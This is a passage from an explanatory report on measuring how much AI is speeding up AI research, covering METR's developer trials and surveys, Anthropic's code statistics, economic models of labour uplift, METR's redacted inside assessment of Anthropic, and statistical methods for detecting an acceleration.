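Even an acceleration caused by AI may be brief. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of kernels, the programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If kernels already reach half of the maximum possible efficiency, AI can at most double their efficiency. After that, overall progress depends on the parts of the work where AI helps less.

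Researchers have mostly measured AI's contribution as labour uplift, which is how many times faster people work with AI than without it. They have estimated it using randomised trials, staff surveys and counts of output.

### Randomised trials

Between February and June 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, then decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The same people did both kinds of task in the same months, so new chips, new colleagues or a discovery elsewhere could not explain a difference in completion time. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. The tools are now long out of date, but the gap between perceived and measured speed still matters for interpreting surveys that ask developers how much AI speeds them up.

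METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI now reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so neither result rules out zero effect.

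METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the trial lost the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

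Leaving out the tasks that AI speeds up most can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer's tasks would take 200 hours without AI. AI cuts half of the work from 100 hours to 90 and the other half from 100 hours to 10, so it doubles the developer's overall speed. If the developer submits only the first half to the trial, METR measures a speed-up of 1.1 times.

Time also became harder to measure. Developers who use AI agents often work on something else while they wait, so it is unclear how many hours to count for each task. METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but then even more people would refuse to take part, and the results would be less precise.

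A company could avoid much of this by comparing a new model with the previous one instead of with no AI. It could give the new model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the others, and few researchers would refuse to take part. The trial would measure the gain from one generation of models, and the company could multiply the gains from successive trials to follow the trend. But a company has few teams, and because they share code and ideas, the teams with the old model might also speed up.

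Even a perfect trial of this kind measures only how quickly people finish tasks, not whether those tasks improved the next model.

### Staff surveys

Surveys are cheaper and don't require anyone to give up AI. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question.

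Speed and value differ because people take on extra tasks when AI makes them quick. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks, so the academic seems to be almost four times as fast. But the academic would not have built the website without AI, and it may add little to the research. Asking about value is the better way to measure AI's effect on progress, although respondents find that question harder to answer.

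On one of the value questions, respondents estimated an uplift of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. The trend would hold if respondents exaggerated by a constant factor, but people may exaggerate more as they become more enthusiastic. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email responded, and they may have had unusual views. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged the effect in 2025.

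Anthropic's staff report a larger uplift. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people from its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The poll asked about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded most low-value extra work, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that the true uplift was probably somewhat lower. METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and for the granularity and framing of its questions, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall risk. By November, according to Cotra, Anthropic's employees were informally reporting a roughly 12-fold uplift from internal models.

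Even when asked specifically about AI, survey respondents can't always separate its effect from other changes. A researcher whose experiments finish sooner because the company bought more chips may credit AI. Individual researchers may also overlook work that AI agents do for the company without their involvement. METR recommends asking managers or staff who study productivity, since they are used to judging whether a tool is worth its cost.

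### Counting output

Counts of output don't depend on anyone's memory or opinion. Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality.

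Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR argued that the figure still implies a large uplift, though some of his colleagues disagree. In his simplest model, a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. If coding took up a share β of working time before AI, and researchers now produce M times as much code but no more of anything else, then:

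labour uplift = M^β

With half of the time spent on coding and eight times as much code, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.8.

This result hardly depends on whether more code can make up for less of the other work. If it mostly can't, researchers would shift their time away from coding, so AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times as much code. They would have much more time for other work, and their uplift would be 2.75. If more code is an excellent substitute for the other work, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding, so AI would need to make coding only 4.2 times as fast. The uplift would then be 3.1.

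The estimate is more sensitive to how much time researchers used to spend coding. If coding took up only a third of their time, the uplift falls to 2, the cube root of 8. Kwa also considers that AI may mainly speed up low-stakes code, which would lower the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write longer code for the same purpose. In METR's 2025 trial, the central estimate was that developers wrote 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's increase in code by that figure leaves 4.4 times as much useful code and lowers Kwa's range to 1.8–2.1. His best estimate of the uplift is about 2.5.

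The timing of the increase suggests that wordier code doesn't explain most of it. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the second quarter. Claude already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and Kwa doubts that newer models write much wordier code. Anthropic could check by having a model remove unnecessary lines from samples of old and new code and comparing how much each shrinks.

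Dividing the total by the number of contributors keeps hiring alone from raising the figure. But the count includes code for Anthropic's products, which may not help develop its next model, and it leaves out experimental scripts that researchers never merge. Human review has also become a bottleneck at Anthropic. If useful changes have to wait for a reviewer, the company can write much more code without making much faster progress.

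Kwa's models also assume that AI does not speed up work other than coding. If AI made that work even 1.3 times as fast, his simplest estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Anthropic's evidence on research judgement is mixed. The company took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and had Claude models suggest a next step. A separate Claude model rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

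Counting discoveries would be more informative than counting lines of code, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that companies measure what share of their technical advances AI produced. Companies would have to confirm that each advance works at full scale. In one Anthropic experiment, AI agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

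### From labour uplift to progress

Labour is only one input to software progress, and software is only one source of overall progress. Cotra therefore calculates how large the uplift must be to double the overall pace in two steps. If software supplied a share s of earlier progress and compute keeps growing as before, then:

overall acceleration factor = s × software acceleration factor + (1 − s)

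As in the comparison of company thresholds, software progress must become 3 times as fast to double the overall pace if s is one half, or 2.5 times as fast if s is two-thirds.

The next step accounts for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute are equally important, using a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas:

software acceleration factor = √(labour × experimental compute)

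Labour and experimental compute are each expressed as a multiple of what they would have been on their old trends. If experimental compute stays on its trend, the labour uplift has to be the square of the software acceleration factor. Doubling overall progress requires a software acceleration factor of 3 or 2.5, and so a labour uplift of 3² = 9 or 2.5² = 6.25. Cotra widens the range to 4–9 because the size of Anthropic's acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

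Uplift here means that each person works faster, as if they did nine days of work in one. Nine times as many people would achieve less than this. Under Forethought's median assumption about the effect of suddenly adding researchers, tripling the pace of software progress would take about 39 times as many researchers.

The required uplift also grows over time, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner while the number of human researchers still grows at the old rate. Suppose efficiency normally triples each year, and research input has to grow as fast as efficiency to keep the pace steady. If software improves twice as fast for six months, efficiency ends up 1.73 times higher than it would have been. Sustaining the doubled pace then takes 2 × 1.73 ≈ 3.5 times the usual research input, which requires a labour uplift of 3.5² ≈ 12, compared with 4 at the start.

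Cotra guesses that, after several months of faster progress, Anthropic needs an uplift of about 10. She notes that this is close to the 12 its employees report. The match is weak support for either number, since her estimate could be far off and the employees' reports are informal. The calculation is also very sensitive to the pace. If software had improved three times as fast for those six months, the required uplift would be 81, far more than anyone at Anthropic reports. In that case, either the difficulty of finding new ideas must be rising more slowly than the example assumes, or something besides AI's help to researchers must have contributed to the speed-up.

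The same formulas show how much acceleration each measured uplift could produce. The table assumes that software supplied half of earlier progress.

| Evidence | Date | Labour uplift | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR trial, returning developers | Late 2025 | 1.2× | 1.1× | 1.05× |
| METR survey, value of work | Early 2026 | 1.4–2× | 1.2–1.4× | 1.1–1.2× |
| Anthropic staff poll | March 2026 | 4× | 2× | 1.5× |
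| Kwa's estimate from code | Mid-2026 | 2.5× | 1.6× | 1.3× |
| Informal staff reports, from Cotra | November 2026 | 12× | 3.5× | 2.2× |

The METR figures mostly describe people outside the leading AI companies, and all but the last row predate the newest models. Still, only the speed-ups in the informal reports are large enough to explain a doubling of overall progress.

Kwa expects a lower uplift, about 3.5, to be enough to reach Anthropic's threshold. He uses an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour a weight of 0.55, so an uplift of 3.5 doubles the pace of research. But training compute would not grow any faster, so by Cotra's first step overall progress would be only 1.5 times as fast. Combining her first step with Greenblatt's weight gives a required uplift of 5.3 to 7.4.

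### If compute cannot replace labour

Cotra's formula, like Forethought's model, assumes that labour can substitute well for scarce compute, which sceptics dispute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is higher the more easily one input can replace another. If σ is below 1, the gains from extra labour have a limit. In the earlier harmonic-mean example, σ was 0.5 and the limit was a doubling. If σ is zero, more of either input is useless without more of the other.

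*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from how much more compute per employee OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used as compute became cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. If a 1% fall in the relative price of compute leads to 2.6% more compute per employee, σ is 2.6.

The first model gave almost exactly that, 2.58, which means that labour can replace compute quite well. The second model assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest training runs. These experiments had become more expensive because the biggest runs grew faster than chips got cheaper. Its estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

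The required uplift is very different in the two models. These figures are for the case where labour and compute have equal weight at the start and experimental compute stays on its old trend.

| σ | Uplift for software 2.5× as fast | Uplift for software 3× as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (first model) | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| 1 (Cotra's assumption) | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 12 | 26 |
| 0.5 | Impossible | Impossible |
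| 0 (second model) | Impossible | Impossible |

Whitfill and Wu's second model also challenges Eth and Davidson's argument that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. In this model, the developer also uses those algorithms in its biggest training runs, so an experiment has to achieve more to be comparable to those runs, and the same chips can run no more full-scale experiments than before. Better algorithms would relieve the compute bottleneck only if researchers could learn enough from smaller experiments.

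The data can't show which model is right. There were only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff numbers included people who did no research. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. In the second model, this implies that the number of full-scale experiments a company could run never changed, and they concede that this could make its estimate badly wrong. The first model's estimate depends on how compute is priced, and another pricing method lowered its σ to 0.89. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they later wrote with colleagues, calls these findings inconclusive.

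That paper proposes giving teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute and comparing their progress. To save money, a company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If they expected little speed-up from either alone but a lot from both together, σ would probably be low, and even a very large increase in labour would do little to speed up progress.

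### Dividing an acceleration between AI and other causes

A monitor can compare an uplift estimate with a measured acceleration to see how much of the acceleration AI leaves unexplained. Suppose a company's overall progress has doubled in pace and its labour uplift is 4. By Cotra's conversion, that uplift raises the pace to 1.5 times what it was, so AI accounts for half of the acceleration. Either the rest came from other sources or the uplift estimate is too low. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). With these weights, and software supplying half of earlier progress, that implies an uplift of about 7.

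The company can check its records of compute and staff to see whether they explain the rest of the speed-up. A lucky discovery is harder to identify, but it should improve one part of training much more than the others, whereas AI assistance should speed up many unrelated projects at about the same time. Retraining the model without the new method would show how much that method contributed. If AI made the discovery, the resulting speed-up should count as due to AI, even though a count of code or a survey of researchers might miss it.

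### Whether AI's contribution sustains itself

AI can cause a large acceleration without making it self-sustaining. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates how strong the feedback must be for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in human staff or compute. Doubling compute efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If efficiency has historically grown as fast as research input, then for acceleration to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double research productivity, an increase of about 15% per point.

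The paper estimates from engineers' reported uplift that each point has raised research productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, 4.5 points raise productivity only about 1.5-fold, so the acceleration would fade without more staff or chips. The true figure is lower if engineers exaggerate their uplift, although the paper also finds that the figure has been rising.

The 15% threshold depends on the estimate that efficiency grows threefold a year, the same rate as research input. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead, as Ho thinks most likely, and research input still grows threefold, the threshold falls to about 7%. The estimated 9% would then already be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration.

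## What did the first inside assessment of a developer find?

To work out how much of an acceleration is due to AI, a monitor needs data that only the developer has. In 2026 METR got some of this data when Anthropic let it study internal records and question staff. METR published its assessment on November 5.

### How METR carried out the assessment

METR's staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their work was equivalent to two and a half people working full time for those eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and data on how employees used AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

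The evaluators also saw measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could refuse individual requests and redact any non-public information, but METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

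These terms gave METR more independence than it had in a smaller evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 that it published on September 1. For that evaluation, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text, but METR ran a few tests on Mythos 5.1 itself. In the longer assessment, METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it couldn't repeat any of Anthropic's tests to check the scores.

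### How much faster Anthropic's models improved

The public part of METR's case relies on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to an online guide, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable to public ECI scores. They can still be used to measure Anthropic's pace, which only requires comparing AECI scores with each other.

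Anthropic looks for a change of pace by fitting two straight lines that meet at a break. If the break is at time T, then:

score before T = a + s₁ × t

score after T = a + s₁ × T + s₂ × (t − T)

The acceleration factor, s₂ / s₁, is the slope of the second line divided by that of the first. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of posts on LessWrong, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year.

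The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in the models' scores. Like the public index, AECI depends on statistical assumptions about what counts as an equal step in capability. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the acceleration factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the scores alone can't rule out a very small acceleration.

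METR also repeated the analysis with models from all developers and got a factor of only 1.4. It suggested the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. In the second case, the lower figure may reflect the competitors' tuning more than Anthropic's pace.

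Most of the team endorsed METR's overall estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. This judgement also drew on evidence that Anthropic redacted, and it applies only to well-specified tasks. News coverage tended to omit that last qualification. AP (2026), for example, summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

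METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster, so software must have supplied the extra progress. The table shows the pace of software progress that each estimate implies, assuming that software supplied half of the earlier progress and that compute growth was steady at other developers too.

| Estimate | Overall progress | Software progress |
|---|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9× (1.5–2.8×) | 2.8× (2–4.6×) |
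| Other assumptions about difficulty | 1.1–2.9× | 1.2–4.8× |
| Models from all developers | 1.4× | 1.8× |
| METR's overall judgement | 2× (1.3–3×) | 3× (1.6–5×) |

In the main analysis, software progress is close to three times its earlier pace, which is the threshold Davidson chose as his danger line. The estimate for all developers is less than twice the earlier pace, so it falls below his threshold of two for a first warning sign. However, Davidson's baseline was 2020–23, and METR's began in 2024. If software progress was already faster by then, these estimates would be higher on his baseline.

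### What the unreleased models added

The apparent speedup in Anthropic's public models could be explained by a single jump when it introduced Mythos, a line of models larger than its Opus models. For example, if capability normally rises 15 points a year and one new model adds an extra 10 points halfway through a year, the total gain that year is 25 points. The pace then seems to be about 1.7 times as fast as before, even though the underlying rate hasn't changed.

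Later models' scores can show whether the pace of progress also increased after the jump. Six months after the jump, the best model should score about 7 points higher if the old pace has resumed, or about 14 points higher if the pace has doubled. METR had scores for several unreleased models, and they were too high for a jump alone to explain. Mowshowitz notes that the newest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's documentation for a Haiku model, to 1.9.

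An unreleased model has no release date, so METR used the day when the model became available to most Anthropic employees. A monitor who does this has to date every model the same way. Suppose employees get each model six weeks before the public does. If the monitor used release dates for old models and internal dates for new ones, a year's progress would seem to take only 46 weeks, and the pace would look 13% faster than it was.

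According to dprkay, two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public models and score within two points of them, so they are probably different versions of the same underlying models. If so, they aren't independent evidence of a faster trend.

### A jump and a faster trend together

METR's rebuttal works against a jump alone, but not against a jump followed by a smaller acceleration. dprkay fitted a jump at the first Mythos model together with a change of slope, and this matched the data quite well. The slope after the jump was 1.63 times the earlier one. Under the table's assumption about software's share, software progress would still be about 2.3 times as fast as before, not counting whatever software contributed to the jump.

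Compute could explain part of the gap between Mythos Preview and the Opus models that followed it. dprkay suggests that Anthropic might have trained Mythos Preview with about as much compute as the trend from Opus 4.5 and 4.6 would predict, and the later Opus 4.7 and 4.8 with much less. Mythos Preview would then look far ahead of the later models partly because their compute fell below the trend. This would be consistent with METR's finding that the growth of training compute did not accelerate. Knowing how much compute each model used would settle the question, but those figures aren't public.

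The date of the break is also debatable. If Mythos was the first model to speed up research substantially, the faster trend should begin some time after employees got access to it, because researchers have to learn to use a new model and their improvements then have to go through training. A break in October 2025 makes more sense if the acceleration began with an earlier model, such as Opus 4.5. When dprkay allowed ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview before the slope could change, the new slope was 1.69 times the old one.

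The measured pace also depends on which models are counted. The Opus models alone have recently improved by almost 35 points a year, faster than the Mythos models. dprkay thinks Anthropic may be distilling Mythos into the Opus models. If so, part of Opus's rapid improvement comes from smaller models catching up with larger ones, which can't continue once the gap has closed. A monitor who followed only Opus could mistake this for a lasting acceleration.

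METR warned that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. If the normal pace was 18 points a year instead of 15, for instance, a recent trend of 29 points is 1.6 times as fast, not 1.9. METR also noted that AECI's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. dprkay suspects that any such index, even one with better benchmarks, tends to produce straight lines, because benchmark developers respond to progress in models and model developers respond to benchmarks. That would tend to hide a gradual acceleration.

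dprkay's own guess is that METR is right about the current pace, but that for much of 2026 it was closer to 1.5 times the old one. The error bars are wide enough that the whole pattern could also be noise.

### Whether AI was the cause

METR estimated that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. By that estimate, if the pace has doubled, progress without AI's contribution would still be 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

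Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration was due to AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. But the number of researchers was also growing before October 2025, so hiring can explain an acceleration only if Anthropic hired faster than before or found better people. METR had the staff numbers, which should help to test this, though they don't measure how good the new recruits were.

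The informal reports of a 12-fold speed-up came from polls on the company's Slack, in which employees voted with emoji. METR treated them as very loose evidence. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life". So the acceleration METR attributes to AI came mainly from people working with AI tools.

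nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation. Nobody credited AI research assistants with OpenAI's similar acceleration in 2024, which came with its reasoning models. Perhaps Anthropic was simply late to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. If AI assistance had added a second doubling to the first, the best models in the industry should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't.

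This explanation is compatible with METR's view that factors other than AI were important in late 2025. A late switch to a better training method would raise the pace once and then leave it steady, while help from AI should keep growing as the models improve. If the pace rose again during 2026, as dprkay guesses, that would favour AI as the cause, but the public scores are too imprecise to establish that it did.

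METR's evidence on this question is mostly secret. One Anthropic researcher gave a different explanation, but the published quotation reads, "My favored interpretation: [redacted non-AI factor]". Readers can't tell whether this explanation is the same as nostalgebraist's or how strong the case for it is.

METR at least does not seem to have found what it expected. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

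### What Anthropic had reported about itself

Anthropic's earlier reports on its own research gave the public much less warning. The February report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It relied on a staff survey, a set of research tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, none of which the company published in full. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR had seen some of this material only because of other work with Anthropic.

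When METR reviewed the report in May, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative answer. METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests had since shown that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating such a field. A lack of public reports is some reassurance about a released model, but very little about one that only the developer can use.

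METR recommended larger and more detailed surveys, and evidence that could give earlier warning of progress. The next report, published on August 14, covered the period up to July 15. It also disclosed a model that Anthropic had no plans to release, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credited the company with disclosing a lot that it didn't have to.

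The August report was less informative about the pace of research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) relays the public version, in which Anthropic stated that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate of the speedup was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". According to Brinsa, METR's calculation with the private figures gave 1.97 for one leading indicator.

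The public statement was consistent with that central estimate. But a reader who knew only that the factor was below 2 might have guessed 1.2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's threshold is also a factor of 2, and the gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. Anthropic published only which side of the threshold its estimate was on, so readers couldn't tell how close the estimate was to the threshold or how uncertain it was that the true factor was below it.

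The delay also meant that the public did not learn until November 5, 113 days after the period covered by the report ended, that METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold. If Anthropic was progressing at twice the old pace, it would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in more than seven months. METR published only a week after it finished its work, so most of the delay came before anyone outside the company could report the findings.

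A few days before METR's assessment, Anthropic had warned in a filing for its public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, argued on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In its amended filing of November 10, Anthropic declared that it had. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

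Anthropic's policy requires only an expected doubling, so the company could make this declaration without accepting METR's estimate. Monitors can use the declaration as a warning about the months ahead, but it doesn't show whether or when the pace doubled.

### What access and redaction allow

METR could publish its general conclusions but not most of its best evidence. A table in its report lists the kinds of evidence that Anthropic redacted, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Estimates of algorithmic progress are the most direct evidence of the pace of software progress, so without them readers have to infer that pace from a capability index and METR's assurance about compute.

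Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. He defended the redactions with the company's usual argument that the details could help competitors. This argument is plausible for a description of a training method, but less so for a ratio. Anthropic allowed METR to publish the 1.9-fold rise in AECI, and competitors would learn from a similar ratio for compute efficiency only that a faster pace is possible, not how to achieve it.

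Publishing everything might not have settled the matter. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. But publication would have let other experts offer their own interpretations. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

Redactions caused less difficulty in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI acting outside their developers' control. The companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The pace of research may be harder to report on openly because the best evidence of it is also valuable to competitors.

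Anthropic also controlled the investigation's scope. METR had planned to check how the company divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had also discussed a job at Anthropic and then declined an offer, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

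To its credit, METR disclosed these problems itself, but it had no power to demand the missing data or publish what Anthropic had redacted. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full assessment, a suggestion he attributes to the journalist Kelsey Piper. A subpoena could compel Anthropic to give legislators evidence that METR could see only with the company's permission.

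## How soon could a real acceleration be told from noise?

METR dated Anthropic's acceleration to October 2025 and published its estimate on November 5, 2026, about 13 months later. The investigation took less than three of those months. Part of the remaining delay is because a few models scoring above the trend may reflect either a real change of pace or ordinary scatter, and it takes more models to tell which.

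### Testing for a change of slope

Change-point detection is a set of statistical methods for finding out whether and when a trend changed. An analyst first fits one straight line to all the scores and adds up the squared distances between the scores and the line. The analyst then fits two lines, one before a possible break and one after it. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the question is whether they fit better by more than chance allows. A common measure is the F-statistic:

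F = ((S₁ − S₂) / 2) / (S₂ / (n − 4))

S₁ is the sum of squared distances for one line, S₂ is the sum for two lines, and n is the number of models. With 20 models, if the second line reduces the sum from 216 to 144, F is 36 / 9 = 4. If the pace had never changed, chance would produce an F at least this large about 4% of the time.

That 4% is correct only if the analyst chose the date of the break beforehand, and analysts usually search for it. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems' judgement about experiments with that of human experts, tries every release date that leaves at least three models on each side and puts the break where F is largest. With 20 models, there are 15 dates to try. Fifteen independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would give at least one false alarm 54% of the time. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but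 still well above 5%. To correct for the search, an analyst can simulate many series in which the pace never changes, run the same search on each, and find the value that the largest F exceeds in only 5% of them.

Searching for the break date also makes the estimate of the new doubling time less certain. *TasteVal* accounts for this by repeating the search in each resampled dataset when it calculates the estimate's range.

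Epoch AI has used a criterion called BIC, which penalises a more complicated trend for its extra parameters. With 20 models, a line with one bend has to reduce the squared distances from the data by about 26% to score better on BIC than a straight line. Epoch AI also fitted smooth curves, because a gradual acceleration has no single break date.

### The trade-off between false alarms and delay

Suppose a capability index normally rises 14 points a year, and models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the pace doubles, scores rise an extra 14 points a year. A monitor could report an acceleration when a new model scores two standard deviations, or 6 points, above the old trend. The extra gain reaches 6 points after 6 / 14 = 0.43 years, or about five months.

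A lower line gives an earlier warning but more false alarms. The table assumes that the monitor tests one new model a month.

| Alarm line | Time for the extra gain to reach it | Chance of a false alarm within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 2.6 months | 87% |
| 2 standard deviations | 5.1 months | 24% |
| 3 standard deviations | 7.7 months | 2% |

After five months, a new model still has only a 50% chance of scoring above the two-standard-deviation line, because half of the models fall below the new trend. That chance takes more than eight months to reach 90%. The example also assumes that the monitor knows the old trend exactly, which makes detection easier than it would be in practice.

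A doubling of software progress alone, Davidson's first warning sign, takes longer to detect. With software supplying half of the earlier progress, the index rises only 1.5 times as fast. The extra gain is then 7 points a year, which takes ten months to reach the line.

### A test on simulated accelerations

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues tested whether their capability index could reveal an acceleration. They simulated models whose capabilities rose steadily until a set date, then two, four or eight times as fast. One set-up had 30 benchmarks and 600 models spread over ten years, with each model scored on a random quarter of the benchmarks. They estimated the models' capabilities from these scores, then fitted a line with one bend to the best models, estimating the date of the bend from the data. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the two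 slopes passed a threshold.

When noise was moderate and all models accelerated, the method detected a doubling within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect, and an eightfold increase made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

The method also raised many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. One likely reason is that the second line is often fitted to only a few models, so its slope can easily be twice as steep as the first line's by chance.

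With so many false alarms, an alarm is weak evidence unless an acceleration was already likely. Suppose the chance of an acceleration in a given period is 10%, and the method detects 90% of accelerations. Over 1,000 periods, it would detect 90 accelerations and raise 342 false alarms, so only 21% of its alarms would be real. A false-alarm rate of 5% would raise that share to 67%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

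It can also miss accelerations. On real data, it measured the April 2024 acceleration at 1.95 times, just short of the twofold threshold, so it would not have raised an alarm. A threshold set at the size of acceleration a monitor wants to detect will miss accelerations of that size about half the time, because the measured ratio is as likely to fall below the true one as above it.

The simulated monitor also had more data than someone watching a single company would have. Sixty models a year is plausible for the whole industry, but one developer releases far fewer. If only that developer speeds up, the other companies' models can hide the change in industry-wide data.

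### How much warning would be left

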